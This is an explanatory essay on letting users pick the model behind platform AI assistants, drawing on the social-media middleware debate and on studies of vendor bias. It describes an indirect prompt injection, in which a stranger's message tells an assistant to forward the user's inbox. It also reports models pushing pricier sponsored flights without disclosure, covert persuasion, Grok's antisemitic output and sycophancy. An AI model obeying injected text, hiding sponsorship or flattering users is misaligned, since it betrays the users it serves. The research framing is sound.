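# Letting users choose the AI model behind a platform's assistant, and what it means for safety

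## What it means to choose the model behind an assistant

An AI assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. Phones, messaging services, office programs and online shops now include one, and the company that owns the platform usually chooses the AI model behind it. Some proposals and some laws would let users choose instead. They extend an older idea from social media reformers, who wanted people to pick independent software, known as middleware, to filter and rank their feeds in place of the company's own ranking.

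"Choosing the model" can refer to very different changes. A user might get a different writing style inside the same office program, or might replace the software that reads their messages and sends the replies. The benefits and risks of the choice depend on which parts of the assistant it replaces.

### The parts of an assistant and who controls them

A model is the trained AI system that produces the answers or decides the actions. An assistant is the product a person talks to, which combines a model with instructions, memory, tools and permissions. An assistant that carries out tasks itself, such as sending a message or buying a ticket, is an agent. A platform is a service or operating system, such as WhatsApp or Android, through which people reach content, other people or apps. A vendor is the company that supplies a model or an assistant. A third-party model comes from a company other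 than the platform's owner. On Android, Google is both vendor and platform owner, and its assistant and models share the name Gemini.

Siri AI, the new version of the iPhone's assistant that Apple released on 14 September 2026, is an example of how separate these parts can be. As TelcoNews reported, Apple built the underlying models in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models. The models run on the user's device and on servers under a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system does not make personal data accessible to Apple or anyone else. Google's work can therefore affect the assistant's answers without Google receiving what users ask.

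Control over an assistant's behaviour is split between the vendor that trains the model and the company that builds the assistant. Training determines most of what the model knows, which requests it turns down and how it describes disputed subjects, and a user cannot undo any of that. The company that builds the assistant then writes instructions that the model receives before the user's own words and that users rarely see. These can set a name and a tone, rule out subjects, or steer shopping questions towards one store. The same company usually holds the assistant's memory, the stored notes on a user's past requests and preferences, though many assistants let people read and delete the entries.

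Permissions depend on both the platform and the user. The user can decide whether an assistant may read the calendar, but only if the platform has created that permission and offers it to outside companies.

Someone who swaps only the model replaces the training and nothing else. That matters for vendor bias, which is a tendency for a model's answers or actions to reflect its vendor's interests, views or design choices rather than the user's. If the bias comes from training, a different model may remove it. If it comes from the platform's hidden instructions, the new model will receive the same instructions.

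### Four kinds of choice

Companies have built, or regulators have ordered, four broad arrangements. The table lists them by how much of the assistant the user can replace, from least to most.

| Kind of choice | What the user picks | Who writes the hidden instructions | What opens the apps and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model menu | The model inside the platform's assistant | The platform's owner | The platform's assistant |
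| Hand-off | An outside model, for a single request | The outside vendor, for its own answer | The platform's assistant |
| Rival assistant | The whole assistant | The rival vendor | The rival assistant, through features of the operating system |
| Outside agent | The whole agent | The agent's vendor | The agent, through the user's own account |

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, lets users choose a model from a menu. Copilot had relied on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 24 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that customers could also use two Claude models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They appeared first in Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a customer's work files, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that Researcher either produces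 several reports on the same question or works with one named model, depending on the option a user selects.

Microsoft remains in charge whichever model an employee chooses. Since January 2026 Anthropic has been a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's own product and data protection terms now cover Claude in Copilot, whereas customers previously had to accept separate terms from Anthropic. Administrators can also switch Claude off, which removes it from employees' menus. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers. It switched Claude off by default for those in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, because Claude falls outside Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within Europe. Microsoft does not offer Claude in government clouds.

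Microsoft has since changed the defaults once, by creating a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that is on by default for European and British customers who joined after 25 March 2026. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes Copilot as becoming "the control layer above competing AI model providers". It expects the platform or its agents to do more of the choosing as the differences between models narrow. The menu could then remain mainly as a way for Microsoft to choose among suppliers.

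Apple's Extensions, a feature of the iPhone software iOS 27, are an example of a hand-off: the user still talks to Siri, which passes a request to an outside model when the user asks for it. Before the release, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) described a range of outside services for generating and editing text and images. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT*, any AI company that added support for Extensions could take part, and users would be able to set their favourite as the default for some features. In June, The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* noted that the test version contained the system but that Apple had left it out of its keynote.

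Apple shipped something narrower. Its *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes a "Set Up Extensions" menu but gives instructions only for the ChatGPT extension. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* describes the same menu. Siri AI is in beta and needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a later model. Apple launched it in English, but not on iPhones in the EU. The ChatGPT extension works only in regions where OpenAI offers ChatGPT.

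More vendors may follow. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri-Unterbau* that a code analyst had found private interfaces in iOS 27 that could let apps supply their own Siri extensions, or even replace the server model behind Siri AI. The public could not use them in mid-September. In *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, Levytam (2026) described a separate change in November, a developer preview that lets Siri AI perform custom actions inside other companies' apps, with App Store submissions opening in spring. That change expands what Siri AI can operate but does not change whose model it runs on.

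Even ChatGPT is only a temporary choice in Siri AI. Users must ask for ChatGPT before Siri AI sends it anything, and they cannot turn this requirement off, although users of the older Siri can let it send requests without confirmation. During the summer test period, 9to5Mac found that users could switch a conversation in the Siri app to ChatGPT, but the app went back to Siri after a restart, possibly because of a bug. 9to5Mac also found no way to make ChatGPT the permanent default.

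A rival assistant replaces Siri or Gemini altogether and, in the full version, gets the same access to the phone. No product quite has that access yet. Android owners can set another company's app, such as the one from the AI company Perplexity, as their default assistant. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers rivals' access to key Android functions restricted, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 of these functions, with most of the changes due by August 2027, according to btw.media. The order requires interoperability, the legal term for an outside product's ability to work with a platform's features. It is based on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that binds large platform companies designated as gatekeepers.

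An outside agent uses a website or app through the user's own account, clicking and typing as the user would, without waiting for the platform to give it access. The agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, for example, can search a shop and fill a basket while the user is signed in. The user chooses the whole agent. The platform's owner may not have agreed to any of this and can try to block the agent.

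### One request under two arrangements

Suppose an airline has changed the time of a user's flight. The new time is in one of a dozen unread messages, and a friend is about to leave for the airport to pick up the user. The user asks the phone to read the messages, find the new time and tell the friend.

On an iPhone with Siri AI and the ChatGPT extension, Siri receives this request first. Unless the user names ChatGPT, Siri handles the request alone and OpenAI receives nothing. If the user names ChatGPT, Apple sends OpenAI the request, any attachments and a few details such as time zone, country, device type and language. Apple hides the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but shares a general location.

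Apple's list of what it sends to ChatGPT does not include the message inbox. ChatGPT can look for the flight time only in the material sent with the request, so the user would probably have to open the airline's message and share it. ChatGPT then works out the new time, and its answer appears on the user's screen. Siri, which can send messages, then tells the friend, because ChatGPT supplies only the new time and Siri handles all the actions on the phone.

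OpenAI has seen the airline's message but not the other eleven. How it handles that message depends on whether the user signed in. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* states that the company neither stores requests from people without a ChatGPT account nor trains models on them. For people who sign in, their account settings apply. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, which predates iOS 27, warns these users that OpenAI may log the request and attachments and use them for training. Apple also collects information about the request, since it passes through Siri.

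Suppose a user makes the same request to a rival assistant that has the access Gemini has on an Android phone. The user speaks the rival's wake phrase, and the phone starts the rival instead of Gemini. The rival can get the unread messages through either direct or brokered access. With direct access, it reads the data and operates the apps itself, with the user's permission. With brokered access, it sends requests to a platform-run component that controls what to release or carry out.

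The first difference is who sees the messages. Under direct access, all twelve go to the rival's model, and so to the vendor's servers unless the model runs on the phone. A broker could release only the one from the airline, but then the platform's owner would again be deciding what information the user's chosen assistant receives. Once the model has found the new time, the rival writes and sends the message to the friend, either by operating the messaging app or through the broker. Google's assistant takes no part in this, though Google's operating system still enforces the permissions.

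A mistake is also more likely to reach someone else when the assistant can send messages itself. If ChatGPT misreads the time in the iPhone example, the user sees the wrong answer before anything goes to the friend. A rival assistant that reads, interprets and sends in one run will send the error to the friend unless it stops to ask for confirmation. Worse, one of the twelve messages could come from a stranger and contain an instruction to forward the inbox to an unknown number. If the assistant follows that instruction, which it was only supposed to read, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The same text could spoil ChatGPT's answer on the iPhone, but ChatGPT can't send messages from there.

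The deeper the choice, the less a user depends on any one vendor, but the more parties someone has to trust, check and hold responsible. A person who leaves the flight message to Siri AI depends on Apple for all of it and has little recourse if the assistant favors Apple. They can switch to a rival assistant, but must then trust its vendor with the inbox, and perhaps another company that supplied the model, while the platform's owner still runs the phone. A platform with a single model can test that model itself, but when there are many, somebody has to set a safety floor, the minimum standard every model on offer must meet, and check whether each one meets it. If the friend turns up at the wrong hour, the fault may lie with the model, the assistant built on it or the platform's broker, and the user may be unable to tell which.

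## What the argument over social media feeds established

Social media reformers ran into most of these problems before AI assistants were common. Their main proposals date from 2019 to 2021, and other scholars replied with detailed objections. Some of the software they proposed now exists, so the arguments can be compared with evidence.

### An independent layer between users and platforms

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, set out an early version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019). A protocol is a set of technical rules that any company can build on, and Masnick's main example is email. Someone with a Gmail address can read their mail in Microsoft Outlook, or move to another provider and still write to friends on Gmail. Because users can leave this easily, Google has a reason to treat them well. People who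 leave Facebook, by contrast, lose the contacts and conversations they had there.

Masnick wanted social networks to work like email, with many organisations offering interfaces and filters for the same pool of posts. A user might take a filter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, run it in a non-profit's interface, and adjust it to show more news about the EU. Masnick argued that central moderation of hundreds of millions of posts a day will always remove some posts it should keep and keep some it should remove, because people disagree about what counts as abuse and moderators have little time to look at context. With competing filters, no company would have to decide what counts as abuse for everyone.

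The same essay proposed moving personal data from the platforms to encrypted stores that users control. Masnick expected a business in "agents" that would connect those stores to services and automate small tasks, such as sending an alert when there is news about a company.

In January 2020, Stanford University's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The group started from competition law, but its members soon decided that this did not address their main worry, which was the platforms' power over political speech. The *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, published that November, compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. Masnick hoped to replace platforms with protocols, whereas the Stanford group wanted to leave Facebook, Google and Twitter in place and put independent companies, whose products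 it called middleware, between them and their users.

Fukuyama (2021) summarised the plan in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*. A person opening an account would pick a middleware provider from a menu, much as people pick a web browser. The platform would have to open its API, the interface through which outside software requests data. The provider would then use its own criteria to label, reorder or leave out posts or search results available to that user. For example, a coalition of universities might rate the reliability of sources, while another provider might favour products made in the United States.

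The group left open how much of the platform's work the provider should take over. In the heaviest version, the provider would supply the whole interface and the platform would only deliver raw content. In the lightest version, the provider would add labels to a feed that the platform still ranked. NewsGuard, whose browser plug-in scores news sites for credibility, already did something close to the lightest version. It covered more than 6,000 sources by 2021, when Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published *Radical Proposal*, an article on the plan.

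### Why the Stanford group preferred choice to rules on content

Fukuyama's main reason was that a democracy should not depend on the good intentions of whoever holds power. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), he warned people who liked Twitter's decisions under its chief executive Jack Dorsey that a conservative media company might buy it and start flagging posts in the opposite direction. Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later. Giving the same decisions to a government agency would leave the problem in place, since control of the agency can change at every election.

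American law also rules out much of what a regulator might want to do. The First Amendment protects false and hateful speech unless it incites violence or crime, so Congress cannot order platforms to remove most of it. The Fairness Doctrine once required American broadcasters to present opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, but the Federal Communications Commission dropped it in 1987 after years of Republican attacks. Fukuyama thought the country had since become too polarised for any agency to decide what counts as balanced.

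The case for middleware as a substitute for regulation is partly a judgement about one country. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) accepted that Germany and Denmark can regulate the internet more directly because their citizens agree more and trust the state more. The case is therefore weaker in the EU, although EU legislators have gone furthest in forcing platforms to open up to competitors.

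The other remedies also seemed inadequate to the group. A court case to break up Facebook could take a decade, and one of the successor companies might soon dominate again, because people join the network their friends use. If users were allowed to take their data elsewhere, the most valuable data, records of how they behave on a particular service, would not transfer easily. It is unclear, for example, what a "like" on Pinterest would mean on Facebook. Stricter privacy law might even protect Google and Facebook, which already hold huge amounts of data that newcomers could not collect.

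Middleware would still have needed substantial government involvement. Fukuyama expected that Congress would have to make platforms open their APIs and share advertising revenue, with a new agency working out the details. He told ProMarket that the group would have abandoned the plan if Donald Trump had won in 2020, because a politicised agency might follow the president's orders. Trump has been president again since January 2025, so by Fukuyama's test the American version of the plan is no longer safe to carry out. The ACCESS Act, a bill from the same period and a forerunner of the AI AGENT Act, would have opened large platforms to outside services, but Congress never passed it.

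### Keller's four problems

In July 2021, the *Journal of Democracy* published four replies to Fukuyama and his answer under the title *The Future of Platform Power*. The most practical reply came from Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer. She supported the idea but named four problems that its supporters had to solve (Keller, 2021).

Keller asked whether outside companies could process enormous quantities of platform data remotely and match the service people already had. She was cautiously optimistic because Twitter was working on it. She also asked how middleware would make money, since few companies would offer it without a profit. She did not claim expertise on either question and spent most of the essay on curation costs and privacy.

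Facebook employed tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and no small provider could afford that. Keller suggested sharing the factual part of the work. If a risqué Brazilian pop song went viral, someone could translate the lyrics once for a shared database, and each provider could decide whether to show the song. But facts and judgements are hard to separate, so the database might also spread the large platforms' opinions, leaving users with many providers that all made the same decisions.

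A project had already failed over these costs in the early 2000s, when the web was far smaller. The Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web using lists from organisations they trusted, so that a parent could, for instance, block the sites on a church's list. The organisations never produced the lists, because reviewing websites was hard and thankless and the association offered no way to earn money from it.

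The privacy problem concerns other people's posts. A user can let a middleware company read their own posts, but Keller asked what should happen when a cousin shares breastfeeding photographs with a limited list of friends, or writes in a private thread that Covid vaccines are a hoax. Fukuyama answered that the company should not see privately shared posts at all. That protects the cousin's photographs but leaves the false claim about vaccines unlabelled. By Keller's rough estimate, companies might also miss content from more than 80 percent of Facebook users, while about 13 percent of posts on Twitter were private.

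Facebook had already used this problem against outsiders. It sued Power Ventures, a company that combined feeds from several networks, until the company closed. In 2020 it threatened to cut off New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded political advertisements for consenting users, saying the extension could also see their friends' posts. Facebook had a commercial reason to object, but the privacy concern was real. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 revealed that an outside developer had obtained data about people whose friends had used its app.

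Keller found no convincing way to protect friends' data. Asking every friend for consent would flood people with requests from companies they had never heard of. Lawsuits would come after the data had leaked, and letting Facebook audit its competitors would give it power over them. Masnick's encrypted stores help with the user's own data, but not with a cousin's photographs, which aren't the user's to share. Filtering on the user's device would avoid sending friends' posts to another company if the device could do all the work itself. Fukuyama conceded that he did not know how a provider could operate on Facebook without permission from everyone in a circle of friends, though he thought the problem was smaller on Twitter and Google.

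### The objection that harmful content would spread

The other three replies questioned the goal. Joan Donovan and Robert Faris, who studied disinformation at Harvard, supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), they stressed the role of people who deliberately manipulate online debate and drive others out of it. At a conference in October 2021, Faris asked whether anyone would be happier if middleware had freely spread the claim of a stolen election in the autumn of 2020 (Hendrix 2021, *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*). He expected conservative users to choose between filters from Fox News, Breitbart and Infowars, which would reproduce existing divisions.

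Donovan added that a disreputable kind of middleware was already in use. Activists, then brands and politicians, had learned to push topics up trending lists with scheduling tools and coordinated accounts. She feared that a new industry built on top of the platforms would make these methods permanent, and she wanted librarians to do more of the curating.

*Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (Reisman, 2021) reports that Nathalie Maréchal, of the campaign group Ranking Digital Rights, blamed the advertising business. She argued that middleware companies funded by a share of advertising revenue would have the same reason as Facebook to keep people scrolling, and that money from governments or foundations would bring those funders' priorities with it. She preferred limits on the data platforms may collect, which would push advertisers back towards matching advertisements to the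 page rather than the person. Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan, in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), also traced the harm to the collection of personal data, and called for privacy rights, transparent algorithms and regulation of the dominant platforms as utilities.

Fukuyama accepted much of this. He expected that some provider would promote everything Trump said, and he agreed that middleware would probably reinforce existing bubbles. But he argued that neither governments nor companies may legitimately suppress lawful opinions, however false, and that policy should instead stop platforms from spreading extreme views to tens of millions of people who never asked for them. He thought that if there were many filters, conspiracy theories would mostly stay among people who had chosen to see them.

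Nobody has shown that voluntary filters would reduce a speaker's audience. As evidence that they would, Masnick noted that the alternative sites that welcomed users expelled from Facebook and Twitter had struggled to grow. Donovan similarly said at the October conference that banned broadcasters lost about half their audience almost at once. But these cases show that an audience shrinks when a large platform removes someone for everybody, and a system of voluntary filters would do away with most such bans on political speech. The dispute comes down to a judgment about whether a private company's power to silence a politician is more dangerous than what the politician might say, which no experiment can settle.

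The criticism changed the plan, and by July 2021 Fukuyama had decided that only the lighter version was politically feasible. Platforms would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, which is expensive work, and middleware would deal only with the remaining political material. He admitted that the line between political and non-political content was disputed. The group had also begun to worry about posts that platforms take down at governments' request, because users cannot see what is missing. It had not decided whether middleware should be able to block posts or only label them.

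### What people have built since

In October 2021 Fukuyama described a prototype that ran as a Chrome browser extension. According to Hendrix, Fukuyama thought that such a tool would need a lot of AI to handle the volume of posts, and that so few companies offered one because they lacked an economic incentive.

The large platforms mostly stayed closed. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) found that some had taken moderate steps towards openness, but that X (formerly Twitter) had reversed course. The report, to which Fukuyama, Keller and Reisman contributed, described newer networks built on open protocols, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, as more promising. It defined middleware as outside services that act as a user's delegated agents, and argued that people should be able to combine several. It also addressed the critics' warnings, listing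 polarisation, harassment, echo chambers and loss of privacy among the risks.

Bluesky comes closest to what Masnick described. Anyone can run a custom feed there. When a user opens one, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the feed operator's server, which returns them in whatever order the operator has programmed. Independent labelling services attach tags to posts or accounts, such as a warning about spam. Subscribers decide whether a tag should hide a post, cover it with a warning or do nothing. Bluesky's own moderation still applies to everyone who uses its official app, and users can choose to add more on top of it.

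Few people make much use of the choice. Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025), in *Stuck in the middleware with you*, studied the uptake of Bluesky's feeds, recommended account lists, moderation lists and labels. They found plenty of people willing to create these services, especially for online subcultures and left-leaning users, but demand was minimal and adoption too low for a thriving market. Bluesky offers the technical access that Facebook refused, so the low uptake cannot be blamed on a hostile platform. The payment problem Keller raised may be part of the reason, since Hallinan and colleagues concluded that a conventional market would need much better ways to earn money. Community support could replace money, but it is hard to expand.

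An experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, gives better evidence of what a different ranking can do. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded, without help from X. The extension used a large language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. It moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and comparison groups saw no such change.

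The researchers measured feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Over ten days, people who saw less of the hostile material became about two points warmer, and people who saw more became about two points colder, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers compared it to roughly three years of change in the US population.

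This supports Fukuyama's premise that whoever orders the feed has some political influence. It also shows that an outside group can use a language model to re-rank a major platform in real time, which was still uncertain in 2021. But the researchers chose the ranking, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party might well choose a filter that shows more of them.

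### Keller's problems applied to an assistant

Hogg and colleagues suggested that much of their analysis might soon extend to AI agents. It extends unevenly.

Remote processing has become easier. A feed service must assess a constant stream of posts before the user's next scroll, whereas an assistant usually handles one request and the material needed for it. Small companies can also rent a capable model and pay by use, so they no longer have to build their own. But a rival assistant lacks access to the phone functions that the platform's owner controls, and more computing power can't replace them.

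Funding is less of a problem for AI models than it was for feed filters. Fukuyama doubted that many filter companies could survive on what people would pay, but people already pay monthly subscriptions for ChatGPT and its competitors. However, every request costs the vendor money, and a platform can include its own assistant in the price of a phone. If vendors turn to advertising or sales commissions instead, Maréchal's objection applies again, and the user would have swapped one company's commercial interest for another's.

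Curation costs differ for assistants because a general-purpose model can already translate the Brazilian song and explain most slang, so an assistant's vendor gets much of Keller's shared database as part of the model. Her worry about uniformity also applies. Siri AI, for instance, uses models that Apple built with Google, and many smaller assistants use a model from one of a few large vendors. A person could switch between several assistants and get the same judgement each time because the same training produced it.

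Moderation is harder to carry over from feeds to assistants. In the lighter version of Fukuyama's proposal, the platform would remove criminal material before passing content to the middleware. An assistant writes its own answers, so the platform has no existing content to filter beforehand. The platform could check each answer before it reaches the user, but it would then be inspecting all the output of a competitor's product. Otherwise, each vendor has to prevent dangerous answers itself. Middleware providers could rely on Facebook's moderators, but small assistant vendors would have to pay for their own safeguards or depend on the company that trained their model.

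The problem of other people's data gets much harder with an assistant, because nearly everything in an inbox is private and comes from someone else. Fukuyama's rule for middleware would let a rival assistant see only what its user had written, so it could not find a new flight time in an airline's message. Few people would ask every correspondent for permission. If Apple or Google brokered access, Keller's objection to letting Facebook police its competitors would apply to them too. Current products handle other people's data in several ways, none of which resembles Fukuyama's rule.

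Fukuyama defended middleware by appealing to the right to hold and hear opinions. That argument applies about as well to a politically slanted chatbot as to a slanted feed, but it does not cover an assistant that helps someone commit fraud or build a weapon. A minimum safety standard for such cases would restrict far less lawful speech than a rule against misinformation, so supporters of free choice in feeds could accept one for assistants without contradicting themselves. They would still have to decide what the standard covers, and platforms already had difficulty drawing a similar line between political posts and the rest.

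### Differences that the feed debate did not cover

A feed filter only arranges what people see. Users can scroll past a bad post that it ranks too high, and they can replace the filter if it works badly. But if an assistant buys the wrong ticket or sends a private photograph to the wrong person, switching vendors will not undo the mistake. Careless vendors may still lose customers over time, but their first users will already have been harmed. Relying on switching as the main protection, as the debate over feeds did, therefore makes less sense for assistants, and safeguards such as asking for confirmation before a payment matter more.

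Hostile content is also more dangerous when the model reading it can act. The manipulators Donovan described could push a post up the trending list. An indirect prompt injection might make a feed filter that uses a language model rank a post too high, and the damage would probably end there. If an assistant can send email or make payments, an injection could make it do either for the attacker.

Assistants also compose their answers. Every post in a feed has an author, and a user who distrusts the ranking can open another feed and compare. When an assistant condenses twelve articles into one paragraph, readers cannot see how it chose what to include and how to word it. Fukuyama made a similar point about removed posts, which users rarely notice because they cannot see them. The problem is greater with assistants because they leave something out of nearly every answer. Someone who suspects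 a slant can ask another model the same question, but few people will do that for everyday requests, and the two models may have learned from much the same material.

Finally, an assistant reads data from many apps. The Stanford group worried about companies that each controlled one large channel of information, and a Facebook filter would have learned only what its user did on Facebook. An assistant with full access could combine a person's messages, calendar, location and purchases, which no single app has. Its memory would grow more useful with time, and a user who left would lose it unless they could take it along. A successful assistant could gain the kind of hold on its users that Masnick wanted to take away from platforms. Madhavi Singh argues, in research published by ProMarket, that a few companies could come to dominate even the middleware for feeds unless the law guarantees access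 to APIs and separates middleware providers from platforms.

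## How far a choice of model limits vendor bias

Choosing a different model removes only some of a vendor's bias. A vendor can bias an assistant towards its own products or advertisers, towards a political or moral outlook, or towards flattery that keeps people coming back. Researchers have measured all three kinds of bias since 2025.

### Advertisers and sponsors

OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) in *Just Ask for a Table*. A vendor paid by sponsors has a reason to recommend the sponsors' products even when something else would suit the user better.

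Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle this conflict. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with hidden instructions that encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

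How often a model recommended the more expensive sponsored flight varied widely by vendor. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. But in a second test, where the user had already chosen another airline, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98 percent of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight. The models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor, so one person's good experience with a model is a poor guide for someone else.

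In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly marked as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22 percent of people picked one, about as many as would by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade them, 61 percent picked a sponsored title. Fewer than one in four of these people noticed any bias. When the researchers labelled the sponsored books and warned another group in advance, 56 percent still picked one.

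Salvi and colleagues used models from five vendors and found no significant differences between them, which seems to contradict the wide gaps in the flight test. The instructions probably explain the different results. Wu and colleagues left the decision to the model, so differences in training could show, whereas Salvi and colleagues ordered the models to persuade, and all of them did. Letting users choose the model therefore helps when the company behind the assistant only hints at what it wants, but much less when it gives an order. The owner of a platform with a model menu, such as Microsoft, can give the same order to every model on it.

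Both experiments dealt with paid sponsorship. A platform could use the same kind of instruction to promote its own maps, shop or music service, but neither team tested that.

### Political and moral slant

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left.

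Vendors also differed in perceived political slant. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and on average they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral. They rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, although Musk had promoted them as unbiased. A user who disliked ChatGPT's political slant could have switched to a more neutral model, but might not have needed to, because people found answers less biased and trusted them more when the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance.

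Hall acknowledges that perceived slant is an imperfect measure, because an accurate answer can look partisan to someone who disputes the facts. Neutral wording can also favour the status quo, and doing so on a question such as the death penalty is taking a moral position.

A slant matters more if it changes what users believe. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation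 in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert method would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

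The covert method failed mainly because people seldom talked about anything related to basic income. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40 percent of the group never encountered it. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.

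These results suggest that a secret campaign on a single issue is less dangerous than earlier experiments implied. They are weaker evidence about a slant that affects answers on many subjects, or one that comes from training, because Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions. Participants could also switch between Claude and DeepSeek inside the chatbot, but they couldn't avoid the persuasion this way because the researchers controlled the instructions for both models.

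### How quickly xAI changed Grok

Grok's history in 2025 shows that a vendor can change a model's behaviour quickly. Velez and colleagues recount that in May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by 8 July, xAI had added an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users were complaining of a shift to the right.

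The same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and that evening xAI stopped it from replying. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that, a week later, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

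The New York Times later measured the political effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under the instructions that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises. New instructions can change a model's political answers within days, though not always in the direction the vendor wants.

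A user who picked Grok in June for its politics would have had a different product by mid-July without making another choice. However, the July changes were to instructions xAI wrote for the public version of Grok on X. A company that offered Grok in its own menu of models would write its own instructions, so its customers might have avoided those changes and depended on that company's judgement instead.

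### Flattery

A sycophantic model agrees with users or praises them whether or not they deserve it. Vendors have a commercial reason to tolerate this. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more moral, and that trust may bring them back.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that affirmed their views, while others had a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or none. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

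The difference is small, and the two groups spent about as much time with others. The researchers had also picked dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. But hundreds of millions of people use these products, so a small average effect could still matter.

All the chatbots in this study ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which shows how much an assistant's builder can increase or reduce flattery. Reducing it took more work, because the researchers had to run each of the neutral chatbot's answers through the model a second time to remove any remaining affirmation. A platform that wanted to offer blunt advice might face the same difficulty with whichever model its users chose.

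### The case for agents that answer to users

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that users should control their own agents. It contrasts platform agents, which a large company runs in its own interest, with agent advocates, which would act only for the user. An advocate might run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default because the platforms already have the customers, the data and the money.

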